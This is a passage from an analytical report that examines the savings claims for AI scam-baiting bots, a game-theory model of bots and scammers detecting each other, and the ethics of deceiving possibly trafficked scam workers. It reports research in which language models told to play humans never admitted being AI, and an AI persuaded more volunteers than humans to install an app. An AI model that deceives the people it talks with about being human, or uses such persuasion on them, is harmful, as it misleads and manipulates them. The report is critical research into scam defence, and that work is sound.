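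Automation is a more serious problem for Herley's argument, which applies only when each attempt takes the scammer time or money. He gives spam as an example of an attack that takes almost none of either, so a spammer has no reason to care how many addresses are fake. The closer automation brings phone scams to spam, the less a scammer loses by talking to a bot.

### Where the savings estimates come from

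GSMA reports that TPG's pilot prevented more than A$7.6 million in losses, "based on National Anti-Scam Centre methodology". The centre doesn't appear to have published a method for phone calls, but it does have one for websites. In 2025 it sent more than 8,400 scam web addresses for removal and estimated that this avoided A$89.4 million in losses, based on the average reported loss for each reported address. That is between A$10,600 and A$11,900 per address, depending on whether the centre counted every address it sent or only those taken down.

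Apate probably adapted this method to calls. Kaafar based his June 2025 estimate of A$1.7 million a month on an average scam loss of A$2,365. He attributed that average to Scamwatch in the Australian Department of Education's article.

Kaafar's figure of A$2,365 is probably an average across everyone who reported a phone scam, about 95% of whom lost nothing. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Targeting scams* (2025) shows that 2,179 people told Scamwatch in 2024 that they had lost money to a phone scam, A$107.2 million in total. That is about A$49,200 each, although the median was only A$3,900 because a few people lost very large sums. Neither number is close to A$2,365. But Scamwatch received 41,742 reports of phone scams that year, according to the broadcaster SBS, and dividing the same losses by all of them gives A$2,570 per report. The small remaining difference could be because Kaafar's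 figure covers a different twelve months.

Dividing each savings estimate by the average loss of A$2,365 gives the number of average-sized losses the bots would have had to prevent. The latest estimate, for the disputed 600,000 calls, is about $13 million, which is assumed in the table to be in Australian dollars.

| Estimate | Calls | Hours | Average losses prevented | Per 100 calls | Per hour |
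|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A$1.7 million a month (June 2025) | Unclear | 600 | 720 | Unclear | 1.2 |
| A$7.6 million (August 2025) | 280,000 | 2,600 | 3,200 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| About A$13 million (2026) | 600,000 | 12,000 | 5,500 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The first two estimates work out to the same savings per hour, so Apate may have calculated them from the amount of scammers' time its bots wasted. At that rate, 12,000 hours would have saved about A$35 million, nearly three times the latest estimate. The rate per call is more stable, at about one average loss prevented for every hundred calls the bots answer in both of TPG's totals.

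Stop Scams UK's *SSUK Highlights 2025 26* (2026) also uses one in a hundred, the kind of number people choose when they have no data, for a British phone number that connects people with their bank if they suspect a scam. The organisation calculates that the service would have saved £4.5 million "if 1% of these calls" had each prevented a loss of £1,000. Readers can see that this is an assumption and replace it with their own. It is also more plausible for people who ring because something is already going wrong than for calls that a network stopped before anyone answered.

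One in a hundred is much too high for TPG's calls. The A$7.6 million works out at A$27 per call. Phone scams made up about 22% of the losses reported to Scamwatch in 2025. If they made up the same share of the A$2.18 billion in losses that Australians reported to all agencies, phone scammers took about A$470 million, or roughly 24 cents for each of about two billion calls. If blocking a call saved A$27, the 492.7 million calls that Australian operators blocked in 2025 would have saved their customers about A$13 billion. That is six times the losses Australians reported from all scams that year, so unreported losses would have to be about five times the reported ones to make up the difference.

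Another problem is that the A$2,365 is an average per report, so it should be multiplied by the number of reports that the calls would have led to. About two billion calls led to 41,742 reports, or roughly one report per 48,000 scam calls. At that rate, 280,000 calls would lead to six reports, and the saving would be about A$14,000. This underestimates the true losses because it leaves out people who told another agency or nobody at all. But even fifty times that amount would be less than a tenth of A$7.6 million.

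Other Australian savings claims are no easier to check. Cyber Daily's *Optus says its anti-scam measures have saved Australians* (2024) reports that Optus put the savings from its Call Stop service at up to A$250 million, without giving a method. The National Anti-Scam Centre's *Investment scam fusion cell final report* (2024) credits the diversion of 113 calls with preventing "potentially millions of dollars" in losses. The callers had dialled confirmed scam numbers and heard a recorded warning instead. Somebody who rings a fake bond seller is much closer to losing their savings than somebody about to receive a scam call, so stopping one of those calls was worth far more than stopping one of TPG's.

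### What if TPG would have blocked the calls anyway?

In the savings estimates, the bots also get credit for keeping scammers away from customers, which Mavenir's filter was already doing. The filter was stopping about three million calls a month in early 2024, long before TPG diverted any to Apate. If TPG would otherwise have blocked the diverted calls, as Niesche suggests, answering them with a bot instead makes its customers no safer.

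If TPG diverts only calls of this kind, any saving has to come from the information the bots collect or from the time the scammers lose. The A$7.6 million doesn't seem to include the value of the information. The value of the lost time depends on how much a phone scammer steals per hour of conversation.

Conversations in TPG's pilot averaged 2.6 minutes. If phone scammers took A$470 million in 20 million conversations of that length, they made about A$540 an hour. At that rate, the pilot's 2,600 hours would have been worth A$1.4 million, less than a fifth of what TPG claimed. The disproportionate effect in Herley's model might raise this to A$2–5 million.

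The result depends heavily on the guess that one call in a hundred becomes a conversation. If only one in about 540 did, each hour would be worth much more, and the A$7.6 million estimate would be right. The result also depends on the assumption that the scammers had other victims waiting. If they didn't, they lost almost no money by spending an hour with a bot.

Diverting calls might also help by delaying scammers' switch to new numbers. A scammer whose calls keep failing soon knows to change numbers, but one whose calls are answered by convincing bots may keep using a number that the operator has already identified. The filter can then stop the rest of the calls from that number without having to detect a new one. TPG could check this by comparing how long scammers keep using blocked and diverted numbers, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

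### How much of CommBank's 76% came before the bots?

In 2025, CommBank announced that its customers' scam losses had fallen by 76% between their peak in July to December 2022 and the period from January to June 2025. Most of the fall came too early for the bots to have caused it.

| Period | CommBank's scam losses | Apate's work for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 to June 2024 | Half those of the previous year | None announced |
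| July to December 2024 | Fraud and scam losses down more than 70% in two years | Macquarie University announced the pilot in August |
| January to June 2025 | 76% below the peak | Pilot, with a public launch in June |
| From August 2025 | No comparable figure | The Pollen Team's bots at work |

CommBank's *CBA cuts scam losses for customers* (2024) announced the halving in the same month as the pilot. The bank partly credited NameCheck, which warns customers when the name they enter doesn't seem to match the account. It estimated that NameCheck had prevented more than A$40 million in scam payments that year.

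By the end of December 2024, CommBank had cut its customers' fraud and scam losses by more than 70% over two years. That figure includes fraud, so it isn't quite the same measure as the 76%. If the two are close enough to compare, losses fell from about 30% of their peak to 24% over the next six months. The bots can have caused at most this later drop, about a fifth of the losses that remained in December.

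Apate's bots may have helped protect CommBank's customers. When the bank launched the service in June 2025, James Roberts said that bots had already taken hundreds of thousands of scam calls and that the information was helping to protect customers (CommBank, 2025). But the bank was also adding other protections. Earlier in 2025, it had introduced a check in its app to stop people with a stolen password from getting into an account. Telecom operators were also blocking more calls before they reached CommBank's customers.

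CommBank's fall in losses looks larger because it is measured from the 2022 peak. Losses across Australia peaked that year too, and a comparison that starts at a peak will usually show a steep drop even if nothing special happened afterwards. But CommBank did better than the country as a whole. In the first half of 2025, when its losses were 76% below their peak, losses reported to Scamwatch were 26% higher than a year earlier, according to FX News Group's *Australians report more than 108k scams, financial losses of $175M*.

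ANZ, another big Australian bank, had a similar fall. ANZ (2025) reported that its customers' scam losses fell by 49% and then by another 15%, comparing October to June in each year with the same months a year before. ANZ (2026) reported a further fall of 24%, which makes the total about 67% in three years. ANZ isn't a named customer of Apate, although Apate may have a second Australian bank as a customer that it hasn't identified. If ANZ managed this without the bots, CommBank could probably have come close to its 76% fall without them too.

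The year from July 2025 would be a better test, because the Pollen Team's bots were running for nearly all of it. CommBank doesn't seem to have published its losses for that period, but Bankwest (2026) reported a 43% fall in losses. CommBank owns Bankwest and may share the bots' information with it. ANZ's losses fell 24% over roughly the same months, so the comparison is mildly encouraging for Apate. But the two banks differ in size, customers and security, which could easily explain the gap.

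### Did losses fall across Australia?

Australians reported A$2.18 billion in scam losses in 2025, 7.8% more than in 2024. That was 29.7% below the 2022 peak, according to *Continued action critical to combat fraud*, a statement from the ACCC, the consumer regulator that includes the National Anti-Scam Centre. Most of the fall since the peak came in 2023 and 2024, before TPG diverted its first call to Apate's bots.

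Phone scams are where the bots would be most likely to have an effect, and losses to them fell sharply while online losses rose.

| Reported to Scamwatch | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses to phone scams | A$107.2 million | A$72.5 million | −32% |
| People who lost money to a phone scam | 2,179 | 2,012 | −8% |
| Median loss to a phone scam | A$3,900 | A$3,800 | −3% |
| Losses to text message scams | A$14.0 million | A$18.0 million | +28% |
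| Losses to online scams | A$130.1 million | A$158.5 million | +22% |

The 32% fall in losses in 2025, the bots' first year at TPG, is weak evidence that they protected people. About three-quarters of the fall came from a drop in the average loss, from A$49,200 to A$36,000. The median stayed almost the same, so the average fell because fewer people lost very large sums. Such losses are rare and vary a lot from year to year. The number of victims hardly changed, and it should have fallen much more if the bots kept scammers away from people.

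The timing doesn't fit well either. According to Reverseau, people who reported to Scamwatch had lost A$41 million to phone and text scams from January to about the start of August 2025. The total for the year was A$90.5 million, so more than half of the losses came in the last five or six months, when TPG's bots were fully operating and CommBank's were starting. Late reports could explain part of this, because someone who lost money in June may not have told Scamwatch until September.

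Losses fell again in the first three months of 2026. People reported A$76.7 million in losses to Scamwatch, 17% less than a year earlier, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*. Losses reported to the police through ReportCyber also fell, to A$187.7 million. These figures cover all kinds of scam.

National totals could hide even a large benefit to TPG's customers. TPG blocks about one in thirteen of the scam calls that Australian operators stop. If its customers made up the same share of victims, about 150 would have reported losing money to a phone scam in 2025. Chance could move that number by 15 or 20 from one year to the next, so a 10% fall would be impossible to distinguish from luck. The amount of money lost is an even worse measure, since a single A$2 million loss could cancel out the savings from protecting a hundred other people.

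### A study that could settle it

TPG could test the effect of wasted time by choosing at random which scammers it diverts to the bots. Its filter already identifies suspicious calls, and software could sort the callers' numbers into groups that seem to belong to the same operation. TPG would block all calls from half of the groups and send those from the other half to the bots. Researchers would then count how many calls each group made to anyone in Australia over the next few weeks, which would require data from Optus and Telstra as well as TPG.

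If lost time hurts scammers, the diverted groups should make fewer calls than the blocked ones, or give up on Australian numbers sooner. Customers would face little extra risk, because TPG would already have decided to stop the calls in both halves. The hard part would be sorting the scammers, because a call centre that rents hundreds of numbers could end up in both halves. Its lost time would then reduce the calls in both and make the bots look less effective than they are.

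The same trial would show whether scammers learn. If conversations with the diverted groups got shorter each week, the callers would probably be getting better at recognising the bots. If the groups stopped calling TPG's customers but called Optus's more, the bots would have moved the problem instead of reducing it.

The value of the information needs a different test, because it would be wrong to find a mule account and hide it from a random half of the banks. A bank can instead record when the bot obtained each account number, whether the bank already knew about the account, and how much money its customers tried to send there before anyone else reported it. The bot saved the money that the bank stopped in that interval, minus any that customers later sent to another of the scammer's accounts. CommBank may already have most of this data in its bots' alerts and its payment records.

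## What happens when the scammer is an AI too?

Apate's bots could probably still collect useful information from an AI scammer, but keeping it talking would do the scammer little harm. Apate's founder, Dali Kaafar, goes further and says that, according to game theory, the defender has the advantage when one bot talks to another. Neither Apate nor Macquarie University seems to have published a proof. A mathematical model by other researchers comes closest, but its result depends heavily on how they set it up.

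### How much of the work scammers leave to AI

Apate estimates that scammers use AI in 20% to 30% of scam conversations by text. That could mean a program that runs the whole conversation, or a person who copies a chatbot's suggestions into a chat window. The difference matters because a program can hold thousands of conversations at once, far more than a person has time for. Kaafar told McCarty Carino in January 2025 that Apate's software recognises scammers' bots immediately, but Apate can't count the ones it misses.

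American complaint figures are much lower. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on 2025. They accounted for 22,364 of 1,008,597 complaints (2.2%) and $893 million of $20.9 billion in losses (4.3%), according to PPC Land. Investment scams made up $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. AI-related complaints therefore accounted for about 7% of all investment scam losses, compared with about 2% of losses from all other crimes in the report.

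SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes the $893 million as a minimum. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and someone who falls for a well-written message usually can't tell who or what wrote it. A few complaints may report AI that the scammer didn't use, for instance if the scammer only advertised an "AI trading" scheme.

The best evidence from inside the business comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance and investment scams in South-East Asia. Most were low-level scammers, many of them coerced, but 30 had held other roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT every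 day.

These workers mostly used AI as a writing aid. They had it rewrite rough drafts to sound like an upper-class professional, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, or write a reply based on the chat history. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Fewer than 35% of the interviewees described anything closer to automation, such as software that varies the opening "wrong number" message or lets one worker answer several victims at once.

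Nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end. Insiders said that coerced workers were still cheaper than paying for a language model. Senior staff also kept for themselves the last stage, when the victim hands over large sums. But in one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, mostly by following scripts in text chats. A language model could do much of that work, and models have become cheaper and better since the interviews.

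Some email scammers already seem to have automated part of their work. In the conversations analysed in *Send to which account?*, 12.4% of scammers' replies came within a minute, but only 1.3% took between one and five minutes. People typing by hand would be unlikely to send so many replies within a minute and so few in the next four, so many of the fastest replies were probably automatic, though not necessarily written by a language model. The median reply took 3.3 hours, which looks more like a person replying between other tasks.

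### Can an AI win a victim's trust?

Gressel and colleagues tested this on 22 volunteers, who each chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for a week. One partner was a person and the other was a language model, but the volunteers thought both were people and that the study was about online friendship. Both partners followed a plan based on scammers' playbooks, and on the seventh day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

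The AI got 46% of the volunteers to install its app, compared with 18% for the human partners. Volunteers also rated the AI as more trustworthy and sent it most of their messages. Its software split long replies into short messages, added typing errors, waited a few minutes before answering and started a new conversation after a long silence. When the AI forgot a volunteer's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the excuse.

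The experiment shows that an AI can keep up the act for a week, but it is weaker evidence that an AI outperforms a scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They recommended a puzzle app while the AI recommended a productivity app, so some volunteers may have just preferred one of the apps. The percentages also represent small numbers, with about ten people installing the AI's app and four installing the human's. By a standard test for paired answers, chance is an unlikely explanation only if all four also installed the AI's app.

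Gressel and colleagues also tested whether models instructed to play a human would disclose that they were AI. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each, and none of the 300 answers disclosed it. Those models are now old, but the result suggests that neither a scammer nor one of Apate's bots can tell whether the other side is an AI just by asking.

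### Wasting a program's time

Kaafar has long welcomed the idea of scammers' bots talking to his. He told Molloy in 2023 that it would be "a big win" if they did that instead of stealing from people. He told McCarty Carino that it would mean no humans ever got scammed.

A scammer's program can talk to a bot and a pensioner at once, so the bot protects the pensioner only if it takes a call or message meant for the pensioner, or if it learns something that helps to stop the scam.

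The program is also cheap to run. Basta and colleagues estimate that a scam-baiting bot using DeepSeek would cost 10 to 30 US cents per conversation. A scammer's bot should cost about the same, plus voice software for phone calls. The average AI-related complaint to the FBI involved a loss of about $40,000. At 30 cents per conversation, that would pay for more than 130,000 unsuccessful conversations.

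When the scammer is also an AI, most of the economic case for wasting its time disappears, as Herley's argument about failed attempts would predict. Kaafar said Apate still keeps some of these conversations going to learn what kind of scam the other bot is running, which personal details it asks for and whether it belongs to a larger campaign.

### Does game theory favour the defender?

Kaafar argues that Apate's bot has an easier task than a scammer's bot. It only has to get information, while the scammer's bot has to make its target act, usually by sending money.

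Apate's bots do have an advantage, because a scammer has to say where to send the money in order to receive any, while a bot can invent every detail it gives away. But the scammer can insist that the target act first, for instance by installing software, which the bots playing Angelina and "Jason" couldn't do. An AI scammer could require this of every target at almost no cost.

The claim is also about a single conversation. A scammer can make money without beating Apate's bot, as long as it finds enough real victims elsewhere.

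*Game of Phones*, the closest published work to his claim from either organisation, doesn't support that claim. The researchers calculated how many points per turn the scammer would gain if both sides played as well as possible. The gain was 0 for DeepSeek, 0.067 for GPT-4 and 0.978 for Mixtral, so the best result for the defender was a draw.

It doesn't refute him either, because the game leaves out the difference he relies on. The bots could try to draw information out of the scammer, but they earned no points for succeeding. With GPT-4 and DeepSeek, they tried it in only 0.1% of turns. A complete set of card details also counted as a win for the scammer, even though the bot made them up and a real scammer would have spent dozens of turns getting a card that doesn't work.

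One comparison in *Game of Phones* is more encouraging for Kaafar. When both sides could learn from earlier games, the scammers got all the card details in 11% to 24% of games, compared with 38% to 49% in *Bot Wars Evolved*, the team's earlier experiment without such learning. But the two experiments used different scams and instructions, so learning may not explain the whole difference.

Basta and colleagues also assume that the bot knows it is talking to a scammer, and they leave out the scammer's doubt about whether the target is real. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, November 2026) presents a model focused mainly on that doubt.

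### A scammer who can't tell bots from victims

In this model, the scammer's target is either a real victim or a bot. The scammer can't see which and knows only how common bots are. In the baseline case, bots make up 30% of targets, so the scammer starts each conversation 70% confident that the target is real.

A scammer who hangs up on a real victim, mistaking them for a bot, loses a payment. Trusting a bot wastes the scammer's time and may reveal a mule account, which the bank can then close.

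The conversation moves through trust-building, the scam story and the request for money before it reaches disclosure. If the scammer grows suspicious at that stage, the conversation can break down and end. The scammer may also quit at any point. The more confident the scammer is, the more likely the conversation is to advance. When the scammer is 70% confident, the conversation has an 82% chance of moving from trust-building to the scam story at each turn, compared with 35% when the scammer is 28% confident.

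After each turn, the scammer gets a green, yellow or red signal. Green means the target behaved like a victim, yellow is ambiguous, and red is suspicious. The colours stand for whatever a scammer might notice, such as odd timing, strange wording or too many questions. Victims and bots can both produce any colour, but with different probabilities.

| Signal | Chance from a victim | Chance from a bot | Confidence after one signal, starting at 70% |
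|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 70% | 20% | 89% |
| Yellow | 25% | 50% | 54% |
| Red | 5% | 30% | 28% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose the target says something ambiguous and the scammer gets a yellow signal. The new confidence that the target is real is

(0.25 × 0.70) / (0.25 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.30) = 0.175 / 0.325 ≈ 0.54

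The top line is the chance of meeting a victim who gives a yellow signal, and the bottom line adds to that the chance of meeting a bot that gives one. A second yellow signal would lower the scammer's confidence to 37%, while a green one would raise it to 80%.

A probing question from the bot, such as a request for account details, raises the chance of a red signal from 30% to 52%. But if the scammer goes ahead at the disclosure stage, a bot that asks gets the details 85% of the time, compared with 30% for one that doesn't.

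Stalling can also make disclosure less likely. When the scammer asks for money at 54% confidence, the conversation has a 36% chance of reaching disclosure at that turn if the bot stalls and a 100% chance if it seems to comply. Satyam and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, so the numbers don't prove that stalling is a mistake, but they do show why a bot built to waste time may be poor at finding mule accounts.

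The scammer gains 100 points when a victim pays, loses 5 for every turn with a bot, and loses 20 for quitting. The bot gains 3 points a turn and 150 for an account. A computer finds each side's best strategy against the other's, repeats this until neither side can improve, and then simulates 2,000 conversations using the final strategies.

In longer campaigns, each side also has a limited supply that it can't replenish. The scammer starts with 50 mule accounts and loses one whenever a bot gets its details. The defender starts with 1,000 personas, each with its own email address, and loses one whenever a conversation with a bot breaks down.

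### How many bots would make scamming unprofitable?

In the baseline case, the bots get an account in 22.9% of their conversations, and 53.4% of real victims pay. The scammer gains an average of 53 points from each real victim, loses 32 on each bot, and makes a substantial profit overall.

In the model, scamming starts to lose money when bots make up between 55% and 60% of targets. By a rough calculation, a scammer who gains 53 points from each real person and loses 32 to each bot would break even at 62% bots. The model's threshold is slightly lower because a scammer who expects more bots behaves differently.

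Information peaks earlier, at a bot share of around 45%, when the bots collect about 81 accounts per thousand targets. Scammers are trusting when there are few bots, and at a share of 5% each bot has a 39.4% chance of getting an account. At 80%, scammers quit more than three-quarters of all conversations and the chance falls to 3.5%.

The threshold depends on an odd assumption that the penalty for quitting equals that for four turns with a bot, although hanging up takes almost no effort. If quitting carried no penalty, a scammer in the model could always hang up at once and lose nothing, so a larger share of bots would reduce its earnings but never cause a net loss. Finding each new target does cost real scammers something, which could create a threshold, but there is no reason to expect it near 58%.

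Even if the 58% figure were right, Apate would be far below it. By the rough estimate for TPG's pilot, the bots took part in about 0.9% of Australians' phone conversations with scammers. To reach 58%, they would need about 28 million conversations a year in Australia alone, and Apate reports 2.5 million in its whole history. The model therefore supports using bots to collect information much more than it supports using them to make scamming unprofitable.

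AI could reduce the share of bots further. Satyam and colleagues simulated a scammer who reaches eight times as many people while the number of bots stays the same. Bots became rarer, the scammer grew less careful, and the chance of disclosure rose from 16.4% to 39.4%. But the scammer held 3,934 conversations before running out of mule accounts, up from 1,077. If about half of the real victims paid, as in most of the paper's simulations, roughly 1,900 people would have lost money instead of about 380.

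The effect was similar when each turn with a bot cost the scammer an eighth as much. The scammer stayed longer and revealed accounts more often, but still earned more per conversation. A defender who counted only the revealed accounts would think the bots were working well and miss the rise in the scammer's earnings.

### Better detection against better acting

The paper's most optimistic result concerns an arms race in which scammers get better at detecting bots while bots get better at imitating victims. The paper measures each skill from 0 to 1, where 0 gives the signal probabilities in the table above.

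| | Scammer's detection | Bot's mimicry | Bot conversations that yield an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 0 | 22.9% |
| Only bots improve | 0 | 0.75 | 51.8% |
| Only scammers improve | 0.25 | 0 | 11.3% |
| Only scammers improve | 1 | 0 | 2.4% |
| Both improve | 0.10 | 0.25 | 23.3% |
| Both improve | 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.0% |
| Both improve | 0.50 | 0.75 | 36.7% |

Better detection never quite stops disclosure, but a small improvement causes most of the drop. In a separate test, bots that asked probing questions got an account in 22.9% of conversations at first, more than twice as often as cautious bots. Once detection reached 0.25, the probing bots lost their advantage because their questions had become the easiest way to recognise a bot, and both kinds got an account in a little under 10% of conversations.

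Satyam and colleagues conclude that the defender gains when both sides improve at the same pace. Their figures don't test this, because mimicry is ahead of detection at every step after the baseline. It is two and a half times as high at the first of these steps and one and a half times as high at the last. A fair test would set both skills to 0.25, then both to 0.50, and so on.

A deeper problem is that the paper doesn't specify whether mimicry or detection changes the signals first. Mimicry blends the bot's signals with a victim's, while detection pushes bots towards red and victims towards green, so the result depends on which comes last. With mimicry at 0.75 and detection at 0.50, the bot gives a red signal 56% of the time if detection comes last and 18% if mimicry does.

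The simulations seem to apply mimicry last, after detection. With perfect detection, raising mimicry from 0 to 0.50 increased the share of conversations that yielded an account from 2.4% to 8.7%. That couldn't happen if perfect detection exposed every bot regardless of its mimicry. So the defender has an advantage largely because the model lets good mimicry cancel good detection. This may be realistic for written messages, where a perfect imitation leaves nothing to detect. It is less convincing when the scammer can check something outside the conversation, such as whether an app has been installed.

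The scammers in the model also have little reason to protect their accounts. They lose no points for revealing one to a bot but lose 20 for quitting, so late in a conversation, a scammer who strongly suspects a bot can be better off revealing the account than hanging up. This probably inflates the disclosure rates. It may also explain why detection hardly affected the scammers' earnings, which stayed between 12 and 20 points per conversation in all the arms-race simulations.

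### One set of emails behind the model

Satyam and colleagues fitted the model to one real deployment, the email system in *Send to which account?*. They adjusted two of the scammer's costs so that the model matched a disclosure rate of 31.7% and an average of 10.3 messages before disclosure, and so that some scammers gave up. They set the other probabilities and rewards largely by judgement.

The model matches its targets only loosely. Its 22.9% is well below the target of 31.7%, and the researchers explain that settings closer to the target produced scammers who almost never quit. The target is also doubtful, because it doesn't match the deployment's counts. The paper defines the model's average of 9.9 turns as covering all conversations, including those with real victims, and not just the time to disclosure. Its closeness to 10.3 therefore doesn't show a good match.

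The deployment doesn't show how AI scammers behave. The long delays suggest that people wrote many of the scammers' replies. The model assumes a perfectly rational scammer that knows exactly how common bots are. That assumption may fit a future AI better than it fits the people who wrote those emails, so the data can't confirm the model's account of how such a scammer behaves.

The researchers argue that their conclusions hold for any rewards and costs that meet four conditions. Three of these compare a defender's reward with a scammer's reward or cost. One, for instance, requires that an account be worth more to the defender than quitting costs the scammer. But the two sides are scored separately, so multiplying all the defender's points by ten could meet those three conditions without changing what either side does. The conditions therefore can't guarantee the conclusions. The paper also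 gives two different figures for the scammer's average earnings, 28.03 and 14.81, in what appears to be the same baseline case.

In all 16 simulated campaigns, the scammer ran out of mule accounts before the defender ran out of personas. The starting numbers made this almost inevitable, because a typical campaign lasted about 680 conversations and only about 200 of those involved a bot, so the defender could have lost at most about 200 of its 1,000 personas. Real scammers can also rent new accounts for a small share of the takings, while each simulated scammer had 50 and couldn't replace them.

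Hossein Siadati, the second author, works for Cybera, a company whose scam-baiting work the paper mentions alongside Apate's. He and two of his co-authors also wrote *Send to which account?*, so the same people supplied both the data and the model. Siadati has a commercial interest in the conclusion that organisations should deploy more bots together. He and his co-authors do acknowledge many of the limits, though. They describe their thresholds as properties of the model rather than forecasts, and they call for controlled trials.

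### How often do scammers notice?

The model's results depend on how quickly scammers recognise a bot, and there is very little evidence about that. When McCarty Carino asked Kaafar whether scammers often recognised the bots, he replied with the length of the calls and a story about his team celebrating the first time a scammer swore at one. According to CIO&Leader, the scammer was angry because he had learned he'd spent more than half an hour talking to a chatbot. So a bot can fool a scammer for that long, but scammers sometimes find out.

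When a scammer stops replying, it is hard to tell why. Some of the scammers who replied in *Send to which account?* but never gave an account number may have recognised the bot. Others may have lost their email address or found a better prospect. Scammers who gave an account number replied faster, after a median of 2.4 hours compared with 6.9 for the rest. Slow replies could mean that the scammer was suspicious or just had a low opinion of the target.

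Other developers don't trust their bots to pass as human. *Anansi*, the system for studying job scams, brings in a person when the language model's replies might seem artificial. In *Send to which account?*, the people who could edit drafts changed 31% of them before sending, though many changes were tiny.

The WhatsApp experiment gives some idea of how much a motivated scammer might notice. A few volunteers had doubts during the week, usually because their AI partner knew too much or was too kind, but nearly all of them decided it was human. After the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 picked the right one. Hindsight and having only two options made that easier, but there were clues for people who had a reason to look, as a scammer who has met Apate's bots before would.

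Scammers also screen their targets for reasons unrelated to AI. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had to find out a target's age, job, family, daily routine and investment experience in the first few conversations. They dropped people who had little money, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. A bot that answers every request with another question could fail this screening without anyone suspecting it is a bot.

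Scammers who screened their targets more strictly would lose real victims. Gressel and colleagues suggest that people could expose an AI by asking it to count things or solve a spatial puzzle, and a scammer could try the same on a target. But a confused pensioner who has just heard that her bank account is in danger may also fail the puzzle or hang up. Such tests also go out of date as models improve. An AI scammer could instead compare voices, pauses and favourite phrases across thousands of calls without the victim noticing. In the model, each scammer works alone, but real operations may share what they learn.

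Developers can make this harder by training bots on how real victims talk, as Satyam and colleagues recommend. But O2 used calls by Jim Browning, a well-known British scam-baiter, for Daisy, according to Alsyefi and colleagues. Daisy could therefore copy baiters' habits, which is also a risk with the YouTube calls that Kaafar's team used.

Apate could measure part of the problem by checking its own transcripts to see whether scammers accuse the bot of being a machine in a growing share of calls. It doesn't seem to have published such a figure. The figure would miss scammers who suspect a bot but hang up without saying so, so Apate would also need to check whether callers who have already spoken to one of its bots hang up sooner on the next one.

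## Is it lawful and fair to deceive the people who call?

Most of the ways Apate deceives scammers are probably lawful, although the law is unclear about recording calls meant for real customers. Fairness is harder to judge, because some of the scammers are captives whose managers punish them for an unproductive day.

### Who is on the line

The UN human rights office (OHCHR) estimates in *A Wicked Problem* (2026) that at least 300,000 people from 66 countries work in South-East Asia's scam operations. The figure relies partly on an estimate from May 2024, so it may be out of date. Many of these workers live and work in guarded compounds that they can't leave. OHCHR doesn't count everyone in the compounds as a trafficking victim, but it concludes that recruiters deceived most of them about the work or the conditions. Most of those who knew they would be committing fraud still didn't expect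 to be locked in and beaten.

Reports of a July 2026 briefing by the IOM, the UN's migration agency, disagree about how many people traffickers have sent to the compounds. PBS News' *Criminal gangs increasingly lure victims to work in online scam centers* (2026) gives hundreds of thousands, while DVB (2026), a Burmese news outlet, gives tens of thousands. Global Issues' *Forced online scams* (2026), a reprint of a UN News article, says hundreds of thousands every year. If the workforce is near 300,000, that annual figure would require the compounds to replace most of their workers each year.

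Official records can't show how many of the workers are captives. According to OHCHR, the authorities removed 6,364 people from one economic zone in Laos between September 2022 and December 2024, but formally recognised only 25 of them as trafficking victims. Interviews are biased the other way, towards overcounting captives. Most of the low-level scammers who spoke to Gressel and colleagues were trafficking survivors, but the researchers found many of their interviewees through charities and survivor networks.

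Many of the people Apate's bots talk to probably don't work in compounds. Lawler, Lyneham and Dowling (2026), in *Gender, technology and trafficking in persons*, report that other online fraud networks tend to be smaller and rarely use forced labour, though their source for this dates from 2014. Some of the scammers who contacted CHATTERBOX, the research system in *Victim as a Service*, used "alaye", a codeword by which Nigerian scammers recognise each other. A bot that answers a fake bank call may well be talking to a paid employee in an ordinary call centre, while one that spends two weeks in a romantic chat about bitcoin is much more likely to be talking to a captive. Apate doesn't seem to have published any estimate of where its scammers work.

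### What a wasted hour costs the worker

Survivors told OHCHR that managers tortured low-performing teams in front of everyone at morning assemblies. A Sri Lankan man said people who missed their monthly targets spent hours submerged in water tanks. Managers also denied workers food, added fines to their debts and threatened to sell them to harsher compounds. Shifts lasted 16 hours or more.

When a bot keeps one of these workers busy for an hour, the syndicate loses some income, but the worker may be beaten. How much a lost hour matters depends on the worker's earnings target. A Thai survivor reported a target of $9,500 a day, or nearly $600 for each hour of a 16-hour shift. A Bangladeshi survivor had to sign a contract to bring in $200,000 over 18 months, which is only about $23 an hour. If managers punish whichever team does worst, bots spread evenly across the teams would change which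 workers suffer without changing the number who do.

Text scammers handle dozens of chats at once, so a long conversation takes less of their time than its length suggests. CHATTERBOX's longer conversations averaged 44 messages over about eight days, and scammers wrote roughly two-thirds of them. At a minute per message, the scammer's share would take about half an hour. Counting on a promising target who never pays probably hurts the worker more than the lost time does.

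Without the bot, the worker would have spent the time robbing someone, who has done nothing wrong either. But a worker who misses a target can be made to stay at the desk longer. If the worker makes up the loss in that extra time, the bot has deprived the worker of sleep without protecting anyone. Otherwise, the bot may have spared a victim, but it has also exposed the worker to punishment.

A better argument for the bots is that syndicates would have less reason to traffic people if their compounds were less profitable, but this would take far bigger losses than Apate can cause. OHCHR reports that syndicates often reopen or move soon after a police raid and quickly replace the workers they lost.

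Nobody seems to have measured the harm to workers or the number of victims spared. Researchers who interview survivors could ask whether managers ever punished them over a target who turned out to be fake. Until then, a bot that tries to get an account number is easier to defend than one that only uses up time. The email conversations in *Send to which account?* usually went on well after the scammer had revealed an account number. A bot talking to a romance or investment scammer, who may be a captive, could stop once it has the number.

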